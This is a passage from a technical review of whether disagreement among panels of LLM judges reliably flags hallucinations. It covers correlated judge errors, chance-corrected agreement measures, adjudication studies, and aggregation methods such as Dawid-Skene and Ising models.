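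The worst results came from 500 questions that have no answer, so the right response was to decline. The generators made up a confident answer 88% to 93% of the time. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.578 for Llama and 0.528 for each of the other two generators, and the best scores based on consistency or token probability ranged from 0.483 to 0.587. Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" of methods that rely on a model's output.

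Chauhan claims that these methods must fail on such questions by construction. That is true of consistency and token probability if the generator always gives the same answer with high confidence, but a judge could recognize that a question has no answer. The judges failed in an experiment with four models and one scoring prompt, and they might do better if first asked whether the question could be answered. The AUROC values are also imprecise, because only 36 to 60 of each generator's 500 responses were right.

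Missing knowledge may do less harm when models answer a question separately than when they judge a given answer, because the answers they invent will usually differ. Two models shown the same invented date may both accept it as plausible. Chauhan's experiment tests judging and repeated answers from one model, but does not compare answers from different models.

Models can independently give the same wrong answer if they guess in the same way. For questions about obscure people, Chauhan suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes fall back on the most common answer for that type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an occupation. Two models that do this would agree on a false occupation for a person even if the error appeared in neither model's training data.

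### How many independent judges a panel contains

An evaluator who uses a panel of models to check claims against a document needs to know about shared errors in their verdicts, which Kohli's study measures most directly. The nine judges, from seven developers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

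In the main test, each judge read two short texts and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to asking whether an annual report supports a sentence in a summary. Kohli used 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

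For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the *phi coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two lists of zeros and ones:

φ = (p_12 − p_1·p_2) / √(p_1(1 − p_1)·p_2(1 − p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two judges' error rates and p_12 is the share of items on which both are wrong. The measure is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Its average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. At that value, if two judges each have the panel's average error rate of 32% and one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time.

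The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The average of k independent verdicts has a variance of σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one verdict's error. If each pair of errors has correlation φ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k instead. Setting this equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

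Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. Five such judges are equivalent to 1.95, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1/φ, about 2.6. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16 for the nine judges.

In Kohli's simulation of independent judges, which kept each judge's tendency to confuse particular labels at each level of difficulty, the majority was right on about 94% of the items. The real majority was right on only 72.0%. (The simulated figure is higher than the 87% for nine judges in the Condorcet example, partly because three labels let the wrong votes split.) The results were similar on two other sets of the same general kind and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses:

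| Test | Mean φ | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Simulated independent votes | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The error rate of unanimous votes matters more to a disagreement filter than the panel's overall accuracy, because the filter passes those votes. In the Condorcet example, unanimous votes were almost never wrong. Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong on 37% of items, about four times as often, so disagreement was a real warning even though the filter would have missed the 29 unanimous errors.

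The effective number of votes, 2.18, measures how much averaging reduces error, but it is a poor estimate of how often every judge misses a false claim. With m = 0.32 and s = 0.39, the floor formula predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 13% of the items. They were all wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, and on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels. Much of the correlation must therefore come from errors that only some of the judges share. Two independent judges with the same error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of the items, so the nine judges were all wrong less often than "two effective votes" might suggest.

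Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering made the problem slightly worse. The mean φ rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the models sharing ways of reasoning and so reaching the same wrong conclusions, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers changed almost nothing.

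Choosing judges from different developers didn't make them independent either. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, not far above the average of 0.389 for judges from different developers. Correlations varied widely between pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161. Evaluators can't infer these differences from who developed the models, so they have to measure them.

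### What counts as an error in Kohli's tests

In all of Kohli's tests, judges choose one of two or three labels, so those that are wrong have little room to differ. Even with three labels, two wrong judges will agree half the time if each picks at random between the wrong labels. Kohli notes that the correlation may be different for open-ended text.

The labels are also open to dispute. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Every judge was "wrong" on 51 items. Fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label on 22 of these, and on average 35% of the annotators agreed with the panel's answer. On such items, the judges may have reached a defensible but less popular reading, and counting it as a shared error inflates the correlation.

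But contested labels can't explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer items, the effective number of judges rose only to 2.67. RewardBench, where the better response is known in advance, had the lowest effective number of the four tests. The judges share errors even on items with a clear answer, though the contested items make it hard to say exactly how many errors they share.

Kohli's claim that difficulty explains little of the gap needs a similar qualification. Sorting the items into three levels of difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the MNLI gap, and using ten levels accounted for 13.5%. But difficulty here is measured by human disagreement, so an item that is easy for people and hard for every current model counts as easy, and the models' joint failure on it appears as unexplained correlation. The panel misses the error in either case, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because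 a panel that fails on a particular kind of item might improve if one judge learned to handle it.

The comparison with people is the least secure part of the study. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on MNLI, more than twice the figure for the nine models. The calculation draws ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, so it doesn't track individual people across items. This means it can't detect whether two people tend to make the same mistakes, as the calculation for the models can.

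### Confident errors that other judges repeat

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests judges that are newer and differ more in design. Two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The paper compares each with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The material included essays by language learners, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. If different designs led to different mistakes, a decision model would pair well with a language model.

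To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets that use rating scales, 84 in all. The three language models had each judged the same items, for a total of 252 verdicts. In 242 of these (96.0%), the language model had given the same wrong rating as Jev.

If all the judges are too strict, their ratings will often match in this way even when they share no specific mistake. The researchers therefore calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong rating on other items with the same criterion and human rating. That rate was 50.3%, so shared strictness explains at most about half of the matches. For the Decider, the language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

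A panel would have had little chance of exposing Jev's errors. Only ten of the three language models' 252 verdicts differed from Jev's, so all four judges gave the same wrong rating on at least 74 of the 84 items. The median of the models' ratings could differ from Jev's rating only where at least two models did. That can have happened on at most five items, so the median repeated at least 79 of the 84 errors.

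Using more capable judges made little difference. With high reasoning effort, the language models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch used each vendor's more expensive model instead, the rate was 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider. They didn't test the vendors' top models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The selection makes these rates higher than they would be for ordinary errors. When Jev is very confident in a wrong rating, the item probably contains something that points strongly towards that rating and misleads other judges too. When all of Jev's errors on the rating scales are included, the language models still repeated them more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the essays. The repetition was greatest where Jev was most confident. An evaluator who skips second opinions on a judge's confident verdicts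 would therefore miss many of the shared errors, but a second opinion from these models would seldom have exposed them.

Shared training may be part of the cause. The published training code for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Luna, to label some of its artificial examples. A model trained on another model's labels can learn that model's mistakes, even if the two come from different companies and work differently. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the same is true of Jev.

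Shared errors may also come from the judges' instructions. Human raters gave the learners' essays one of the top two ratings in 36% of judgments, while Jev and the three language models did so in no more than 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, such as how many errors an excellent essay may contain. Judges given the same incomplete instructions can all depart from the human standard in the same direction, and adding judges from more developers wouldn't correct that.

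The Decider was an exception on these essays. The language models were wrong in all 36 of their verdicts on its confident errors, and in 20 of those they gave an even lower rating than the Decider had. The errors were in the same direction but differed in size, so measuring the spread of the ratings could still have flagged some of these essays. Yes-or-no verdicts would have agreed completely.

As in Kohli's study, many of the errors are open to dispute. On the six sets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. They all gave the same rating to the items in the other ten, which are the clearest cases of several judges making the same mistake.

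## The objection that models disagree where nothing is wrong

A disagreement filter misses the false claims that a whole panel accepts. It can also send reviewers claims that contain no error, because judges disagree for reasons other than hallucination, four of which are common.

Judges may disagree because a claim is ambiguous. If a summary calls the Lyon factory the company's largest, and the factory has the most floor space but not the most staff, one judge can reasonably accept the sentence and another reject it.

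A question may have several correct answers. Two models asked to name one risk from the annual report might answer "energy prices" and "exchange rates", and the report may list both. Correct summaries of a news story can also differ, and differences between models were a weak signal of hallucination in news summaries.

Judges may interpret the *rubric* (the written scoring criteria) differently. Suppose sales grew by 4.8% and the summary gives "about 5%". A judge that allows rounding passes the sentence, while one that requires every figure to match the source fails it.

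The reference label may also be wrong. Evaluators test a filter by comparing its warnings with labels from human annotators. If an annotator misses an incorrect date and marks the summary as supported, but a judge catches the error, the evaluator counts a correct warning as a false alarm.

When a claim is ambiguous, a question is open or a rubric is loose, opposite verdicts don't prove that either judge is wrong. A faulty label doesn't cause models to disagree, but it makes their disagreement look like a less accurate signal of hallucination than it is.

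### Real claims on a four-way scale

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) measured how often recent models disagree about claims that people actually want checked. Jordanov works for Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform and has an interest in the result, since people who distrust single models have more reason to use a fact-checking service. The study leaves out Lenz's own verdicts and publishes every model's verdict on every claim, so others can check the counts.

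The 1,000 claims were the most recent from Lenz's users, as of 21 May 2026, that passed its filters for duplicates and private material. Lenz first rewrote each claim as a neutral statement. Each model then received the claim and its date and had to answer with exactly one of four labels (True, Mostly True, Misleading or False), without explaining or abstaining. Three of the five set-ups, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, relied on training alone. The other two, Gemini 3 Pro with Google Search and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, could search the web.

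All five models agreed on 328 claims (33%). One dissented from the majority on 224 claims and two on 316, and no label had a majority on the remaining 132. Jordanov counts dissent from the majority but doesn't treat the majority label as the truth. No human had labelled the claims, so the study can't show how many of the disputed ones were false.

Agreement depended heavily on which label the majority chose:

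| Majority label | Claims | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 438 | 204 (47%) |
| Mostly True | 76 | 0 |
| Misleading | 74 | 4 (5%) |
| False | 280 | 120 (43%) |

One model's rare use of the middle labels explains part of this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro without search gave each of the two middle labels to only about 3% of the claims, so at most about 30 claims could have been unanimously Mostly True, whatever labels the other four set-ups gave. Claude Opus 4.7 used the middle labels on 45% of the claims. Because of that difference alone, the two models had to disagree on at least 39% of the claims, and they disagreed on 47%. Some of these disagreements may concern the facts, but the two models probably applied the scale differently.

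The scale can't explain all the disagreement. On 329 of the 672 disputed claims, the labels were never more than one step apart. On the other 343, at least one set-up chose True or Mostly True while another chose Misleading or False, and on 211 of these, one chose True and another chose False. An evaluator who merged the scale into two labels would therefore still find disputes on at least 34% of all claims.

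Some of the widest splits come from differences in access to search. For the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, both set-ups with search chose the label True, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro without search chose False. A model without search can't know about a nomination made after its training data ended. Gemini 3 Pro gave different labels with and without search on 25% of all the claims. Such disagreement can reveal a gap in a judge's information even when nothing is wrong with the claim.

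Other disagreements seem to come from ambiguity in the claim. One claim was that wildlife in Vietnam, including elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers, faces threats from habitat loss and is classified as endangered. One set-up chose True, two chose Mostly True and two chose False. Vietnam's last known rhinoceros died in 2010, so a judge can call the claim mostly true because of the other animals or false because it includes rhinoceroses.

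Jordanov argues that at least one set-up must be wrong on every disputed claim, because only one label can be correct. The Vietnam claim casts doubt on this, because the prompt didn't define the labels and more than one is defensible. Human annotators also struggle to agree on such labels, reaching a kappa of only 0.619 on AVeriTeC, an older collection of 4,568 fact-checked claims.

### Why raw agreement misleads

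*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which judges give the same verdict. It is a poor measure of whether they detect the same problems when one label dominates. In each row of this table, two judges check 100 claims and disagree on ten of them, with each judge raising five of the disputed flags:

| Both flag | Both pass | Disputed | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
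| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the judges never flag the same claim. They still agree on 90% of claims because each passes 95 out of 100. Two judges who each flagged five claims at random would agree slightly more often.

For panels of more than two judges, a common chance-corrected measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

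α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if the same verdicts fell on the items at random. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The correction makes a large difference in a study from May 2026. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge GPT-4o mini's responses to two kinds of request. One set of 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as rating a loan applicant. It consisted of 50 original requests and versions with different names and places. The other set had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Cohere's Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini itself, most of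 them smaller or older than the models in the Lenz study. They answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. These are the results in English, with raw agreement first and alpha second:

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95.5%, 0.90 |
| Is safe | 73.8%, −0.04 | 92.0%, 0.60 |
| Is helpful | 90.1%, 0.19 | 90.2%, 0.78 |
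| Gives enough warnings | 82.2%, 0.13 | 80.6%, 0.52 |
| Explains its answer | 77.1%, 0.54 | 77.2%, 0.52 |
| Handles culture appropriately | 85.4%, 0.19 | 53.8%, 0.03 |

Raw agreement on helpfulness was 90% for both kinds of request, but alpha was 0.19 for one and 0.78 for the other. Judges agreed most on features they could see in the text, such as a refusal to answer a violent request, and no better than chance on the safety of the advice.

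Language mattered as well. The researchers translated the requests and responses into five languages and repeated the test. For the safety of responses about violence, alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, while raw agreement stayed near 90%. For the safety of advice, alpha was about zero in every language. (The published results for advice in French and Farsi are identical on all six criteria, which is probably a copying error.)

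Much of the dispute about advice came from Haiku, which rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice in a regulated field. The other judges usually passed them. The rubric made this split likely because its examples of unsafe content included both factual inaccuracy and advice in regulated fields where bad guidance could do harm. A judge could therefore flag a response in which every statement was true. When one judge flags most items and the rest flag almost none, alpha falls below zero even though raw agreement stays fairly high. The uneven flag rates in the dental-hygiene study may have had a similar cause.

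Haiku's reading may be right. In one case, GPT-4o mini predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 for a named loan applicant, with no explanation or caveat. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English response safe and its Hindi translation unsafe, so the same judge applied one criterion in two ways. The human annotator agreed that the Hindi version was unsafe.

A low alpha can mislead too. Judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether an advice request was refused, yet alpha was only 0.40, because refusals were so rare that a few disputes determined the value. An evaluator needs raw agreement to know how many items the judges will dispute, and a chance-corrected measure to know whether their flags fall on the same items. Neither measure shows which judge is right. In the last row of the worked table, all ten flags could be real errors if each judge detects a different kind.

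### What adjudicators found in disputed items

Finding out how often disputed items contain errors requires checking them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, did this for two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, that human annotators had already labelled as consistent with the article or hallucinated. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and its summary, gave a verdict with a reason, and quoted the first unsupported passage they found. A summary counted as disputed if either model disagreed with its label. Two adjudicators settled all 41 disputes among the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 disputes among the 1,600 in SummEval.

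When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). Correcting the QAGS-C labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% with no change to its verdicts. Some of the SummEval labels may have been too strict, since a summary counted as hallucinated unless all three experts gave it the top consistency score. The adjudicators overturned 21 of the 29 SummEval hallucination labels that both models had disagreed with.

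In the published counts, the two models disagreed with each other, which is the case that matters for a filter, on 57 of the adjudicated summaries. The adjudicators found a hallucination in 51 of these (89%), including all 20 from QAGS-C. After adjudication, the overall share of hallucinated summaries was 56% on QAGS-C and an estimated 20.5% on SummEval. Disagreement between these two models was therefore a strong sign of hallucination, which counts against the objection. However, Gemini was the model that flagged a hallucination in 50 of the 57 cases, so the result may owe more to Gemini's ability to find errors than to disagreement itself.

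The adjudication probably favoured the flags, too. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, who saw the models' reasons and quoted passages and applied their own definitions of hallucination. They ruled that there was a hallucination in 107 of the 141 disputes. They didn't recheck the summaries on which both models and the label agreed, so summaries with unnoticed errors stayed in the data as correct.

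*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) used a harder kind of text, 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Of these, 140 came from a prompt designed to insert an error. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the errors in each section of a response, and GPT-5 then judged the same sections. General practitioners and professional fact-checkers served as outside adjudicators and reviewed 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. Most of the rest were sections where the prompt should have produced an error but nobody had marked one.

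Individual annotators found about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicators confirmed. GPT-5 found 71% of those confirmed by the medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers, but it found no error in 173 sections where the medical experts saw one. Annotators caught some of the errors GPT-5 missed, so neither could replace the other.

The study also shows that incomplete labels can misrepresent a judge. When Cecil and Freedman kept only the sections on which all the annotators agreed, the labels contained six errors in 1,339 sections, and 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. When they included the adjudicated labels, the figure was 90%. An evaluator who trusted the original annotators would have discarded a useful judge for raising false alarms.

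The adjudicators often disagreed as well. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they judged nearly every section to contain an error. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. One chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no source for this and treated it as a fabrication, while a medical expert saw no error.

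In 8% of the medical experts' judgments, the expert at first saw no error but reported one after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman note that a persuasive but incorrect comment could have misled an adjudicator.

### Whether a disputed claim deserves review anyway

A defender of the filter can reply that a disputed claim may deserve review even if it is true. If judges disagree about whether the Lyon factory is the company's largest, a reviewer can add "by floor space", which improves the summary even though it contained no hallucination.

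The medical study gives this reply some support. Medical experts found an error in 692 of the 834 sections (83%) and fact-checkers in 596 (71%), so most reviews would have led to a correction. In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts reported an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. But these sections differ from ones that split a panel of models. Nearly half were in the pool because GPT-5 had flagged something the annotators had passed, and the annotators overlooked most errors. A reviewer who followed GPT-5's flags would have found many of the same errors without measuring disagreement.

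The reply also holds only if reviewing a disputed claim is more useful than reviewing an undisputed one. Neither adjudication study fully tested this, because neither had people recheck a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed. An evaluator could test it by mixing some undisputed claims into the reviewers' work and comparing how often reviewers correct each kind.

Whether a review is useful depends on what caused the disagreement. If a claim is ambiguous or a reference label is wrong, the reviewer can clarify the claim or correct the label, so the review is worthwhile even when the text contains no error. If two models name different risks from the annual report and both are right, the reviewer has nothing to fix. If judges disagree because only some of them can search the web, giving them all the same documents is better than reviewing each claim.

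When judges disagree over a rubric, only a few cases are worth reviewing. The first ones in which Haiku labels financial advice unsafe would show an evaluator that the rubric is unclear about whether giving the advice is itself a fault. The evaluator could then decide that question once and rerun the judges, rather than review hundreds more cases of the same kind.

The reply is also weaker when most claims are disputed. A filter that flagged every split would send reviewers 67% of the Lenz claims, which would do little to show them where to start. Flagging only claims whose labels are two or more steps apart would reduce this to 34%, but the filter would then miss any errors behind the smaller splits.

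Even where the reply holds, it justifies using disagreement to choose what to review, but not counting disputed claims as hallucinations. An evaluator who counted them that way in the Lenz data would report a 67% hallucination rate without having shown that any claim was false.

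## Whether better panels or better statistics restore the signal

Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Critics and defenders of disagreement filters first disagree about whether such a limit is fixed. Critics can argue that any panel will share errors because models learn from much the same text. Defenders can answer that evaluators usually pick judges by reputation and count their votes equally, and that measuring the correlations would let them choose a better panel or correct for shared errors in the combined vote. Kohli's tests support the critics, since the stable aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Other researchers have tried both approaches, and some report larger gains.

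### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

To choose such a panel, an evaluator has to measure which models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. The chance level c_exp is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies a_1 and a_2. If every question has n options, it is

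c_exp = a_1·a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)/(n − 1)

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right, so the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If both are right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12, the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.42. If their wrong answers never match, c_obs is 0.60 and CAPA is 0.17. A measure based only on whether each answer is right would give the same value in both cases.

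The researchers had nine judges from 2024 mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to it, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). An evaluator should therefore look for judges that differ from the generator as well as from one another.

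Such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, as in Kim and colleagues' study. Part of the trend may come from the questions, because CAPA also treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

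Avoiding similar judges at any cost is a mistake too, since a judge that guesses at random is very different from the others. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, balance accuracy against overlap using *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the votes reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Their method starts with the most informative model. At each step, it adds the model j with the largest

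I(Y; X_j | X_S)

where Y is the right answer, X_j is the vote of model j, and X_S stands for the votes of the models already chosen.

Suppose half of a set of claims are true and the first judge is right on 80% of them. Its votes provide 0.28 bits of information per claim. Adding an exact copy of this judge provides no more information, while adding a judge that is right on only 70% but errs independently provides another 0.08 bits. The panel's best verdict would still be the first judge's in every case. But when the two judges agree, they are right 90% of the time, and when they disagree, the first is right only 63% of the time. Mutual information reflects this difference in reliability, while panel accuracy does not.

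Turkmen and colleagues tested how accurately a panel answers, not how well its disagreement warns of errors. They turned medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no items and used 80% of them, with the correct answers, to choose the panel and learn which answer each pattern of votes implied. On the remaining items, the best panel of five had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the items in that run, so adding the other four models reduced errors only slightly. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the error rate was 14.1% with a panel of six, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. A method that rewarded accuracy and penalized all overlap did worse on the medical questions because it added weak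 models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Turkmen and colleagues also derive how far a panel could go with unlimited judges. They assume that each judge's chance of error depends partly on a hidden difficulty that all the judges share, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ in this hidden scale. If each judge has accuracy α, the lowest possible error rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

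where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. For judges that are 75% accurate, lowering ρ from 0.75 to 0.45 lowers the floor from 22% to 16%. Choosing judges well can therefore reduce shared error, but the floor disappears only when ρ is zero.

### Estimating each judge's accuracy from the votes

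An evaluator with a fixed panel can still give better judges more weight. If nobody has labelled the claims, the usual starting point is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right labels and the judges' error rates together, by alternating between the two:

1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at each label.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy by comparing its votes with those labels.
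3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each label, and repeat from step 2 with the new probabilities.

The full method separately estimates how often each judge flags unsupported claims and how often it passes supported ones. If a single accuracy p replaces both rates, each judge's vote raises or lowers the log-odds of the label by log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose judges A, B and C check 20 claims, and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. All three agree on ten claims, C alone dissents on six, and A and B each dissent alone on two. A and B side with the majority on 18 claims and C on 14, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 90% and 70%. When C dissents, the method calculates the probability that A and B are right as

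(0.9 · 0.9 · 0.3) / (0.9 · 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.7) = 0.97

C's estimated accuracy falls further in the next round, to 65%, and after more rounds the estimates settle at about 89% for A and B and 63% for C.

Now suppose A and B come from the same family and share mistakes, and C was right on five of the six claims where it dissented. If the majority was right everywhere else, A and B are each right on 13 claims (65%) and C on 19 (95%), so the method has ranked the judges backwards. Because it assumes that judges err independently, it can explain the frequent agreement between A and B only by treating both as accurate. It therefore gives almost no weight to C's dissent, which was the useful warning.

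### Modelling which judges agree

The remedy that Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) propose in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* is to let pairs of judges depend on each other. Ising models come from physics, where they describe magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let J_j be 1 if judge j flags a claim and 0 if it passes it. The log-odds that the claim is unsupported are then

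b + Σ a_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k

where the last sum runs over pairs of judges. The first two terms are an ordinary weighted vote. The pairwise term b_jk counts only when judges j and k both flag the claim, and it compares how strongly they tend to flag together on unsupported claims and on supported ones. If they flag together mainly on supported claims, b_jk is negative and their joint flag counts for less than two separate flags. If the tendency is equally strong on both kinds of claim, b_jk is zero and the rule is again a weighted vote. Modelling the dependence still helps in that case, because the weights no longer treat all agreement as a sign of accuracy.

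In an extreme case, only the pattern of agreement distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. Suppose four judges each flag half of the claims of either kind, but always split two against two on supported claims and always agree on unsupported ones. A single judge's vote then provides no information about whether a claim is supported. A method that treats the votes as independent never moves from its starting probability, while a rule that labels a claim unsupported whenever the judges agree is always right. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a probabilistic version. As the panel grows, the best rule's error falls to zero, but the error of the independence-based method stays at the share of claims with the rarer label. A second proof covers judges that are each better than chance but sometimes err together.

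In the four-judge case, a filter that treats disagreement as the warning would flag every supported claim and pass every unsupported one. But the proofs assume that the true model is known. Votes alone could sort the claims into unanimous and split groups, but could not show which group is unsupported.

The researchers also give a numerical example with three judges, in which the independence-based method gives one label a probability of 97% and the correct calculation gives it 4%. This error has little effect overall, because the vote pattern that produces it occurs on only about 0.25% of items. Over all the patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy only from about 86% to 84%. Two of the three judges are also wrong more often than right, which makes them an odd choice for a panel.

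The tests on real data are better evidence. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct or contained planted factual errors. For a conference poster at ICML 2026, Balasubramanian and colleagues reported new results with a panel of ten. The table gives accuracy for a weighted vote that assumes independence and for the full pairwise model:

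| Task | Six judges, independent | Six judges, pairwise | Ten judges, independent | Ten judges, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Summaries | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.737 | 0.801 |

Gains of six to ten points without any labels count against the view that shared error is fixed. On summaries, the task closest to hallucination detection, the simpler model, which assumes the same dependence for both labels, did slightly better with ten judges (0.806). But neither set of results includes the best single judge, and a single judge often beat the panel in Kohli's tests. The results also measure the accuracy of the final label, not how well the estimated probabilities rank claims for review.

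The pairwise model needs a fairly large panel and many items. With three judges, the eight possible vote patterns give seven independent frequencies, too few to estimate the full model's 13 unknowns. Six judges give 63 frequencies for 43 unknowns. As in Kohli's tests, sharing a developer did not reliably predict which judges depend on each other. The poster reports stronger dependence between models from the same developer on toxicity (0.44 to 0.57, against 0.30 across developers), but on summaries the DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent on each other than models from different developers.

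### Limiting the influence of an outlier

A panel can also go wrong because one judge malfunctions. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a judge whose malformed output makes the software reading it record zero for every score. Averaged over 13 open models, this happened on 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another, and the smallest model failed on 33% of one group of prompts. If each of five judges failed independently on 3.4% of items, about 16% of items would have at least one false zero. A disagreement filter would send many of these to reviewers unnecessarily.

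RoPoLL replaces the average of the judges' scores with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

ŷ = argmin_z Σ ‖z − y_i‖

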